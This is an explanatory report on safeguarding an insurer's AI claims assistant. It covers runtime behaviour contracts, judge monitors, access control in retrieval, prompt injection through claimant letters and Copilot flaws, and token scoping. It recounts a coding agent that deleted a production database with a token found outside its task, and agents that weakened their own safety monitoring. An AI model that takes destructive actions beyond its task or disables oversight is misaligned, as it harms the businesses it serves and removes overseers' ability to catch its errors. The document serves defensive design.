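Three further experiments brought the total to 1,980 sessions. In the longer conversations, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered from every soft breach, Llama 3.3 70B from half and Mistral Large 3 from 17%. Under hostile prompts, average hard compliance was at least 91.1% for every combination of model and attack type.

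The last experiment removed parts of the contract in turn. Without recovery, the overall reliability index fell by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That index includes a term for recovery, so the fall doesn't show that the agents behaved worse. Each of the four models had the same drift score, to three decimal places, with and without recovery, although the theorem implies that weaker correction increases drift. Scores from independent sessions would also rarely match so exactly.

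The paper's definitions are therefore more useful to the insurer than its results. The insurer can use them to distinguish rules that allow a second attempt from rules that don't, but the paper provides no good evidence that adding this monitor makes an assistant safer.

### Contracts over the order of events

Whether an action is allowed often depends on what happened earlier. Paying a claim is fine only after someone has checked the policy, but the payment request looks the same before and after that check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls. Its rules are formulas built from terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually", and software checks each formula as the session proceeds.

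In one of its examples, a refund requires an earlier approval and may not exceed 42 dollars. If the agent has the approval but requests 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call before the refund tool runs. It can instead redirect the agent to a safe action or pass the case to a person. The model receives a message that names the rule and, where possible, the next step.

Unlike a prohibition, a duty to send a confirmation after every refund can't be broken by any single action, because the agent could still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent keeps the duty open, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes.

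Xiao and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each field had 40 tasks, some that the written procedure allowed and some that it forbade. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
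| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

The prompt and the judge stopped most forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The weaker model completed 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent, down from 90%, because the checks don't make a model more capable.

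The same formulas can check recorded sessions. On a benchmark that scores only the final result, 97–99% of Claude 3.7's successful conversations broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Such a benchmark would also count the insurer's correct payment as a success even if it was made before the policy check.

### Contracts that cap resources

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes contracts that limit what an agent may consume. It opens with the case of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Each contract lists the permitted inputs, required outputs, available skills, resource budget, time limit, and conditions for success and for stopping. The contract ends when the agent meets the conditions for success, exceeds a limit or runs out of time, or when someone cancels the run.

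Software adds up the tokens used after each call and halts the agent once the total reaches a limit. The provider reports a call's usage only after the call has finished, so a single large call can push the total past the limit. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it.

On 70 programming problems, agents limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token limit and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9% of the problems, while the other agents solved 60.0%. The difference in solve rate was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

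The three designs suit different rules, mainly because they intervene at different moments.

| Design | What the software checks | When | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | The state of the work and the agent's actions, against hard and soft rules | At every turn | By default, a notification. In the experiments, one rewrite for a soft breach and a log entry for a hard one. |
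| Xiao and colleagues | The order, number and content of tool calls | Before each call runs, and at the end of the session for unfinished duties | The software blocks the call, redirects the agent or asks a person |
| Ye and Tan | Tokens, calls, time and cost | Between one action and the next | The software halts the run |

### A short contract for the claims assistant

The insurer can combine all three. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends giving each rule a permanent number, so that tests and logs can still refer to it after someone rewords the contract. A minimal contract for the claims assistant might look like this.

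| Rule | Condition | Check | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No payment that takes a claim's total above 500 euros without a named approver | Code, before each payment | Refuse the payment and ask an approver |
| R2 | Every reply that says a loss is covered cites a clause in the customer's policy | Code, before the handler sees the reply | Hold the reply and request a rewrite |
| R3 | The cited clause supports the statement | A judge, before the handler sees the reply | Send the reply to a senior handler |
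| R4 | No decision if the policy or the payment history is unavailable | Code, before each decision | Pass the claim to a person and name what is missing |
| R5 | A confirmation letter follows every payment | Code, at the end of the session | Alert staff |
| R6 | No more than 20 model calls on one claim | Code, after each call | Stop and pass the claim to a person |

Code can check R1 exactly. If the insurer has already paid 320 euros on a claim and the assistant requests another 250, the total is 570 and the code looks for an approval. It must look in the system where approvers sign in, because if the approver's name were just a field in the payment request, the model could fill in any name. The code can confirm that an authorised person approved this amount for this claim, but not that the person read the file.

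R4 protects R1 from failed lookups. If the lookup of earlier payments times out and the code treats the missing answer as zero, it will let the 250 euros through. Song therefore distinguishes a failed lookup from one that worked and found nothing. After a failure, the agent may only withhold its decision or hand the case to a person. The contract should specify for each source whether finding nothing counts as proof that nothing exists, which depends on how complete the source is.

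The requirement never to say that a loss is covered without citing a supporting clause has to be split into two rules. The first is that the citation must be accurate, which code can check by confirming that clause 4.2 exists and that the quoted words match. The second is that the clause must support the claim, which a person or another model has to judge, because code can't easily tell whether a clause about a "sudden escape of water" supports paying for a pipe that dripped for eight months.

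Song lets a judge return "indeterminate" as well as pass or fail, and counts "indeterminate" as a failure for safety rules. The insurer should do the same for R3, since an unclear case is a good reason to ask a senior handler.

### What a judge's alarm is worth

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them break R3. The judge catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. It therefore catches 95 of the 100 bad replies, misses 5, and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The senior handlers receive 293 alarms, about a third of which are real breaches.

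Most of the alarms here are false, even though the judge hasn't performed badly. Good replies far outnumber bad ones, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more alarms than the real breaches do. The share of false alarms grows as breaches become rarer.

| Replies in breach | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
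| 0.1% | About 10 | 200 | 5% |

At three minutes each, 293 alarms would take nearly 15 hours to review. The greater danger is that handlers will start approving everything because two in three alarms are false.

Exact checks can reduce the number of replies the judge has to check. If the harness makes the assistant mark every reply that says a loss is covered, the judge can skip the rest. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 replies are marked, including all 100 breaches. The judge then wrongly flags 58 of the 2,900 good replies, so 95 of its 153 alarms are real. This works only if the assistant marks its replies reliably, which the insurer should check on a sample.

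A second judge could review the 293 alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm about 90 of the real breaches and only 4 of the false alarms. But two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one passed work to the other, over 18,000 runs. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed, both failed in 90.0% of cases. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from another vendor made no significant further difference.

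Those agents were doing tasks rather than judging replies, and code scored their results, so a judge's biases could not have caused the overlap. The finding is still a good reason to use different models for the assistant, the first judge and the second judge.

### Prompts, published principles and legal agreements

Software checks a contract rule whether or not the model complies, whereas an instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it. Bhardwaj also put the contract's rules into the system prompt, which helps the model avoid breaches, but words such as "prohibited" and "session termination" triggered Microsoft Azure's default content filter. The filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations until Bhardwaj chose a less restrictive setting and softened the wording. Song's contract doesn't mention the prompt or the model, so engineers can change either without rewriting the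 rules.

A provider's published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes the behaviour the provider aims for in training. It applies to all customers and contains nothing about clause 4.2. It also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as described. The GPT-4o update, for example, broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy.

The legal agreement with the provider covers matters such as price, use of data and liability. A breach may entitle the insurer to compensation, but only after the event. The insurer writes the behaviour contract alone and no other party agrees to it, so it is not a legal contract. The insurer remains responsible to policyholders when the assistant breaks it.

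### Behaviour that no rule covers

A contract checks only what its authors thought to include. If the assistant began to discourage claimants from appealing, it could still satisfy R1 to R6 every day. Bhardwaj warns that a contract with a few shallow rules could produce high scores and "a false sense of security". The proposed remedies are tests under hostile conditions and a standard list of topics for authors to consider, such as data protection and escalation. Both help authors find forgotten rules, but neither can show that the contract is complete.

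Xiao and colleagues tested their own contracts on 5,435 recorded sessions in which an agent had done something forbidden, and the rules caught about 75%. Replacing the most influential check's result with the true answer raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from missing rules rather than errors in applying existing ones. They also say that harmful wording needs a separate check, because their system checks only what appears in tool calls.

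Song proposes continually extending the contract. Staff classify every live session against the rules and turn new kinds of failure into test scenarios. The insurer could also use the overturned drafts it already adds to its test suite. Song illustrates the method with two case studies but did not run a controlled experiment, so nobody yet knows how quickly it would close the gaps.

When the insurer replaces its model, it can keep the text of its contract, but it can't rely on the compliance rates it measured with the old model. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit any certificate of reliability to the model version, mix of tasks and arrangement of agents that produced it. R1 will stop an unapproved payment from any model as long as the payment code is sound. For R3, the insurer has to measure again how often the new model cites the wrong clause and whether the judge still detects those errors.

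## Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential email: enforcing access rights in retrieval

A behaviour contract checks what an assistant writes and does after the model has read its documents, so companies also need to keep confidential text out of the model's input. In January 2026, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, found it summarising emails that their rules should have excluded.

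### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

Access permissions determine which people can open an email or a file. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules can keep material from Copilot even when the user has permission to read it. These rules work with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential", but a label alone excludes nothing. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that an administrator also needs a Copilot rule that checks for the label. Such rules did not cover emails until Microsoft extended them between June and September 2025, according to the copy of its announcement in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*.

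In January 2026 the DLP rules failed to stop Copilot from picking up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite their confidential labels. In service notice CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that the fault did not appear to affect other folders and that customers first reported it on 21 January. On 10 February Microsoft was still rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February. Microsoft did not state in the notice whether the error had always existed or came with a later change.

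The access permissions still worked. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the users had written the emails themselves and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Copilot was summarising messages in people's own drafts and sent folders, which supports this. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The policies still existed, but Copilot was not applying them in those two folders.

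The fault could still do harm. Suppose a claims manager emails a lawyer the highest sum the insurer would pay to settle a disputed claim, and labels the email confidential. A week later she asks Copilot to summarise her recent work, and the summary includes that figure. She pastes it into notes that the whole team reads. The rule was meant to keep the figure out of such summaries, even though she was entitled to read the email herself.

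Office365ITPros tested a repaired system with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Copilot can therefore reveal that an email exists even when the rule works, which may be too much if the project is a secret merger. Bertram lists other remaining leaks, including titles, citations and files that users upload with their prompts.

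A similar test would have exposed the fault. The insurer could put a labelled message about a different invented project in each mail folder and ask Copilot about every project each day. If Copilot's answers included the content of any of these messages, the insurer could report the fault and withdraw Copilot from the staff who handle the most sensitive matters, although it couldn't repair Microsoft's code.

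### How a document reaches the model

The claims assistant has its own document search, so the insurer has to build this protection itself. An indexing program copies documents from the system where staff keep them, such as Microsoft's SharePoint, and splits them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. Another model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a handler asks about a burst pipe, the software converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors, ranks them and copies the best few into the model's input.

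Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out that search systems rank documents by relevance, not by whether the person asking is authorised to see them. The access rights from the original system have to stay attached to the text, and they can be lost at every step.

| Step | How access rights can get lost |
|---|---|
| Copying | The indexing program copies the text but not the list of people who may read it |
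| Splitting | The list stays with the whole document, and the separate passages have none |
| Searching | The search runs under the assistant's own account instead of the handler's |
| Ranking | The software merges results from several sources but has checked rights in only some of them |
| Filling the model's input | The harness reuses passages from earlier in the conversation without checking them again |

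In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service for applications like this, the indexer works out who can read each SharePoint file from the rights on the site, library, folder and file. According to Microsoft, every passage must then carry the resulting user and group identifiers. If a passage lacks them, the service can't return it even to someone allowed to read it, so the error hides information but doesn't leak it. The service also doesn't support sharing links that work for everyone in the company, so a handler who can open a file only through such a link will probably not find it with the assistant.

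### Filtering before or after the search

The insurer can check access rights before or during the search, filter the results afterwards, or keep a separate index for each group of staff. The choice affects both security and the quality of the answers.

Suppose a motor insurance handler is allowed to read 5% of the passages in the index. The software fetches the 20 best matches regardless of access rights, then removes those she isn't allowed to read. If her passages are spread evenly through the results, an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 will remain, and there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none will. The assistant may then answer that it has no information, even though the right document is in the index and she is allowed to read it. To be 95% sure of keeping five passages, the software would have to fetch about 180.

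Real results are rarely spread so evenly. Most of her questions concern motor claims, which she can read, so several passages will often remain. But the results can also be much worse. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect in a synthetic collection, fetching five times as many passages as they needed. With 100 passages in the index, the search found all five of the best permitted passages. With 1,000 it found 10% of them on average, and with 50,000 only 0.2%, because other groups' documents crowded them out.

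*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which studies information an assistant keeps between conversations, found no such loss. Filtering after the search recovered exactly as much permitted material as checking rights first. However, each test history had only eight distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places in the results. The insurer's index would contain many thousands of files the motor handler may not read, so the results from Arceo and Narsing are the better guide.

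If the software checks access rights before it ranks passages, forbidden passages never take up places in the results. In the memory study, this raised the share of permitted evidence in the top five results by about 30 percentage points compared with a search that ignored rights. The check is compatible with good answers because the handler usually doesn't need the passages she isn't allowed to read.

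An index that mixes everyone's documents makes restricted searches slower. Many vector databases link each passage to similar ones and search by following the links, keeping a list of the best candidates so far. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate that if the database discards forbidden passages after the search, the list's length must be multiplied by the number of passages in the index divided by the number the user may read. The motor handler may read 5% of the passages, so her list must be 20 times as long. If a search for five passages normally keeps 50 candidates, hers must keep 1,000.

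Separate indexes avoid this waste but store shared documents several times. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues tested the options in *HoneyBee* (2025), using a million rows of Wikipedia text and simulated staff roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much storage as a single index. One index for each combination of roles took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

HoneyBee is a compromise that duplicates only some documents. It answered queries up to six times as fast as a single filtered index while using 1.4 times the storage. When the simulated permissions followed no pattern, it was only 1.3 times as fast and used 1.9 times the storage. Han and colleagues' method, VEDA, ran about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee in their own tests with one role per query. They also found that a single index with filtering afterwards is more efficient for users who are allowed to read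 most of the collection, such as the insurer's head of claims.

Security depends most on which program discards the forbidden passages. Discarding them in the database keeps them out of the harness, where a single bug could pass them to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls filtering after retrieval "insufficient alone" for this reason. Its example, a system for an officer handling claims, checks rights during the search, filters the results afterwards and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. The insurer could do the same, using the separate index for medical files.

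### Measured leaks

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites an experiment in which fetching passages before checking access rights exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. A working filter still keeps those passages from the model, as it did in the memory study, so the figure is probably best read as the share of queries in which that filter is the only safeguard.

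Two smaller experiments tested systems in which one part was faulty or too permissive. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) ran connectors, the programs that fetch documents from each source, with and without limits based on the user's role. Without the limits, the connectors delivered 76 forbidden items, all personnel policies or finance budgets. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in an application's filter and compared that filter with one inside the database.

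| Study | Leaks without the stronger check | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | 98–100% of searches for another group's documents | 0% |
| *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* | 82% of 100,000 model inputs | None in 200,000 |
| *Context Kubernetes* | 38 of 47 queries | None |
| *Beyond Similarity Search* | 0.2% of 1,000 queries | None in 1,000 |

If the software removes every passage on a forbidden list and the researchers count leaks with the same list, a result of zero shows only that the code works. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* acknowledges that its result holds by construction. The figures without checks are more informative because they show how often ordinary search returns forbidden material to someone who hasn't tried to steal anything.

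*Beyond Similarity Search* reports leaks in two of 1,000 queries under one setup and none under the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A 0.2% rate would still matter to the insurer, because 5,000 requests a day would produce ten leaks.

The access checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Arceo and Narsing found that the checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent contacting the server that confirms the user's identity. The model took three to seven seconds to answer through a commercial API. But *Context Kubernetes* reports that once the connectors had limits, a query that the software sent to the wrong source returned nothing useful.

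Some designs replace fixed permissions with a model that judges whether a user's role should allow access. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85% accuracy with such a filter. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on F1, which counts both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked cases, while ARBITER scored 0.89. A model might help the insurer find files with missing labels, but it shouldn't decide who can read a medical report.

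### Old permissions, powerful accounts and over-shared files

Even an exact filter can apply outdated permissions, because an index usually works with copies of them. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that its engineers built for a customer with highly sensitive documents. Someone who lost access to a document in SharePoint could still see its content through the search index until the next indexing run. If the insurer's indexer runs at 2 a.m. each day and a handler loses access at 9 a.m., the handler can still see the content for 17 hours. Microsoft's customer accepted a limited delay. Companies can shorten the delay by running the indexer more often or by starting it whenever a permission changes.

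A scheduled run doesn't catch every change, though. In the May 2026 preview of Azure AI Search, the indexer detects new rights on a file that has its own permissions, but misses a change to a folder whose files inherit the folder's rights. If the insurer removes the medical team's group from such a folder, the old rights stay in the index until an administrator requests a resynchronisation. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* explains that the service looks up a user's groups when the user searches. A handler removed from the group should therefore lose access without re-indexing.

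Companies can avoid copying permissions by having the assistant query SharePoint directly. Microsoft recommends this for customers who need SharePoint's full permission model and its sensitivity labels.

The accounts that run the system are another weak point. An indexing program needs broad access to copy documents, but developers often grant it more than it needs. Microsoft's engineers warn against the Sites.Read.All permission, which lets a program read every SharePoint site in the company. They used Sites.Selected instead, which limits the program to sites an administrator has approved.

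The search account can be just as powerful. In two preview versions of Azure AI Search from 2025, a request that carried a service key but no user identity returned every document. If a developer had forgotten to attach the handler's identity, the assistant would have seemed to work while ignoring everyone's permissions. Since November 2025, such a request has returned no protected documents. If the service can't check a user's rights, it now returns an error instead of a partly filtered list, much as rule R4 in the insurer's contract stops a decision when a lookup fails.

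Enforcing access rights in retrieval doesn't help if the permissions in the original system are too generous. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much they have permission to see. Suppose a manager mistakenly shared a list of planned redundancies with the whole company in 2022. For years nobody knew where to look, but an assistant can find the list for any employee who asks about job cuts, and every access check will correctly allow it.

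The insurer has to find and correct such sharing at the source. Meanwhile, it can use SharePoint's Restricted Content Discovery setting to hide whole sites from Copilot. DLP rules can also exclude a labelled file, regardless of who has permission to read it. Unlabelled files are harder to exclude. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a rule for Copilot's Cowork tool that covers unlabelled material already classified as sensitive, with release estimated for January 2027.

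### Permitted text from outsiders

An access check confirms that a handler may read a document, but not that the assistant can safely act on it. The handler is entitled to read a claimant's letter in the claim file, but the claimant may have included an instruction for the assistant, such as to approve the claim. The model receives the letter and the insurer's instructions in the same input and may follow either. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

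In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the security company Aim Security had found EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let attackers obtain internal data through Copilot. According to Fortune, Microsoft had fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. In 2026, researchers reported further data-exposure flaws in Copilot (Underhill, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026; AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

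Access checks limit the damage. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 manipulative prompts meant to obtain other groups' documents, and none succeeded when the checks were on, because the software applies the user's rights whatever the prompt contains. However, such a prompt can still retrieve anything the handler is allowed to read, including other claimants' files.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. Everyone involved in an exchange must be entitled to read any document the assistant uses in it. When the assistant drafts a reply to a claimant, it may search only documents that the claimant could also see. An instruction in the claimant's letter can't extract another customer's medical report, because the report never reaches the model's input. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, consider this more reliable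 than screening the text for attacks, and warn that people can miss an attack even when they review both the incoming email and the draft reply.

Under this rule, the assistant also loses access to the insurer's internal fraud notes. The insurer could divide the work into two sessions. In the first, the assistant assesses the claim with the handler's full access but can't send anything outside the company. In the second, it drafts the outgoing letter using only the approved decision and the claimant's own documents. Because the incoming letter can still mislead the assistant during the assessment, the insurer should log which passages each draft drew on and restrict what the assistant can do after it reads text from outside.

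## The PocketOS deletion: limiting what an agent's tools can do

Retrieval checks limit what an agent can read, but its tools determine how much damage it can do, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and there are no reports of an attacker.

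### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion. Many reports mistook the date of his post for the date of the deletion. For example, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) puts the deletion on the Saturday, but Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon".

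PocketOS ran its systems on Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. The deletion required an API token, a secret string that authorises requests, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

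The agent used the token in a single command to delete a volume by its ID through Railway's API. That volume held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation, which Crane called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a model generates such explanations afterwards from the text of the conversation. They are not records of how it chose the command. The command itself is better evidence because Railway published the same command.

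On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

### Four separate failures

The agent did not follow its written instructions. It quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git is the usual tool for tracking changes to code) unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although its purpose was clear enough. Better wording could have covered the deletion, but the model would still have had to follow the rule. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

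The token could do far more than its job required. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab disputes this in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already offered tokens restricted to one workspace or project, but this one covered Crane's whole account, the broadest option. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

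Both accounts are partly right. Railway could restrict a token to one environment, and a token restricted to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and Railway's ordinary tokens could not be restricted by operation. If his domains belonged to the production environment, a project token for that environment might still have been able to delete the volume.

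The deletion also took effect immediately. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but not one made through the API. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirmed that the dashboard had offered this grace period for some time. The safeguard therefore didn't cover scripts and agents, which act faster than people and are less likely to stop and ask.

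Finally, PocketOS lost its backups together with the data. Crane found in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but the old API call had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane could not see or restore these copies himself, so his company's recovery depended on Railway's staff.

### What Railway changed and what it left

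Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when Cooper became involved. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about whether the data could be recovered.

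Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, like those deleted through the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes would have saved PocketOS's data, because somebody noticed the deletion at once. They would be less help to a company that closes at weekends, because a volume deleted at 4 p.m. on Friday would be gone by 4 p.m. on Sunday.

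Railway has changed its tokens less. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens, along with OAuth, a standard way for users to grant outside applications certain permissions. The three token types still differ only in which resources they reach. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access, because it reaches every project in the workspace even if the company has restricted which projects its staff can see.

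In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, dimau, a customer worried about agents, asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that Railway has none. It suggested using Railway's connector for AI tools and instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but such an instruction had just failed at PocketOS. An answer to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access* offers a better workaround. A token should inherit the role of the user who creates it, so a company can set up a separate user with few rights and give the agent a token created by that user.

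Until November, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it. Administrators can now see a list of all workspace tokens, with their creators and dates, and the audit log records each creation and revocation (Railway, *Changelog #0315*, 2026). An administrator could now find a forgotten workspace token, but the list doesn't cover account tokens like Crane's.

Other companies offer narrower permissions. Cloudflare (2026) introduced a token permission that lets a program log users out without giving it wider power to change an organisation's settings. The database host Supabase released restricted tokens in October, according to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026). The customer chooses which projects a token can access and sets each capability to read-only or read-write. The customer also picks an expiry date up to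 a year away, though a year is much too long for an agent whose task takes ten minutes.

The same month, an attacker breached Railway itself using a credential that gave more access than intended. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker stole it from Railway's build servers on 20 October. Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, but the internal system that schedules build tasks accepted it as a trusted client. The attacker could then read stored data about other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. In total, the attacker obtained and decrypted secrets from up to about 100,000 workspaces. Cooper and colleagues believe the main target was credentials for AI providers, so a customer's key to its hosted model needs the same protection as its database password.

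### Permissions for the claims assistant

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the rights it needs for its current task. For the insurer, this starts with giving the assistant its own identity. If the assistant logged in as the handler, the records couldn't show which of them had acted, and the insurer couldn't suspend the assistant without locking out the handler. Railway's API had this problem because it treated the agent's request the same as one from an engineer's command line or a deployment script.

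The assistant should be able to do only what both it and the handler are permitted to do. It should not be able to open a medical claim for a handler who can't open it herself. If she is allowed to change a claimant's bank details but the assistant is not, she has to make that change herself.

| Operation | On what | Limit | Who can go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim file | The claim that the handler has open | Read-only, until she closes it | A handler who is entitled to read other files |
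| Save a draft decision | The same claim | Cannot send it to the claimant | The handler |
| Make a payment | The same claim, to the bank account that staff have verified for it | 500 euros per claim in total and 20,000 euros a day across all claims; permission lasts ten minutes | A named approver |
| Change bank details | Nothing | Never | Staff, after calling the claimant |
| Delete or overwrite records | Nothing | Never | Records staff, with a delay before deletion |
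| Change permissions, logs or monitoring | Nothing | Never | Security staff |

The daily limit is needed because the limit per claim doesn't cap the total paid out. If the insurer handles 300 small claims a day and something makes the assistant pay the 500-euro maximum on all of them, the insurer would pay out 150,000 euros. With the daily limit, the payment service stops after 40 such payments.

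The last row matters because an agent that can change its monitoring settings can disable the monitoring meant to catch its mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Short-lived credentials put these limits into practice. When the assistant requests a payment of 320 euros on claim 8841, the harness requests a credential from the insurer's permission service. The service issues one that specifies the assistant, the handler, the claim, the operation, the maximum amount and the expiry time. The payment service then checks the payment request against these details. It must also check that the credential was issued for it, a check that Railway's scheduling system evidently lacked.

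The harness attaches the credential after the model has output its request, so the credential never enters the model's input or a file that the assistant can open. Someone who stole it could do little, because it would work for ten minutes, on one claim, and allow payments only into the verified account. Crane's token was stored in an ordinary file and gave access to everything in his account.

Staging and production also need different credentials, and each environment's services should reject the other environment's credentials. Then, if an agent guesses wrongly about its environment, as the one at PocketOS did, it gets an error message. The insurer's test system should connect to a simulated bank and have no route to the real one.

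### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside services. Authorisation is optional in the protocol's November 2025 version. Remote servers that use authorisation rely on OAuth, while a server running on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings.

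With OAuth, the agent's software sends the user to the service's sign-in page, where the user sees which permissions the software requests and accepts or refuses them. If the user accepts, the software receives a token and sends it with every tool call. The protocol requires a server to accept only tokens issued for that server and not to pass them on to other services.

Railway's MCP server works this way. Abdelwahab explains that its tokens are short-lived and don't have to be stored on the user's disk, and that the user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. Railway's *Scopes and user consent* adds that the permissions an application requests are only a maximum. If an application requests administrator rights but the user is an ordinary member, the token gets a member's rights.

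Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools. An agent can use a predefined tool on the wrong object. It can also bypass MCP if it can run commands and finds another token on the disk, which is how the PocketOS agent reached Railway's API.

The protocol carries the token, but the service behind it has to enforce the limits. Supabase's restricted tokens did not work with its MCP server during the trial period, so customers had to give any agent they connected full access. Since October the server has checked the token's permissions on each tool call, and Supabase's dashboard lists the tools each token can use. Before connecting an agent, the insurer should try a forbidden call and confirm that the service rejects it.

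### Fixing the plan before the agent reads: CaMeL

Permissions set by hand suit an assistant with one job. A general assistant might book a flight and then send invoices, so no single list of permissions fits all its tasks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out permissions for each task, mainly to defend against prompt injection.

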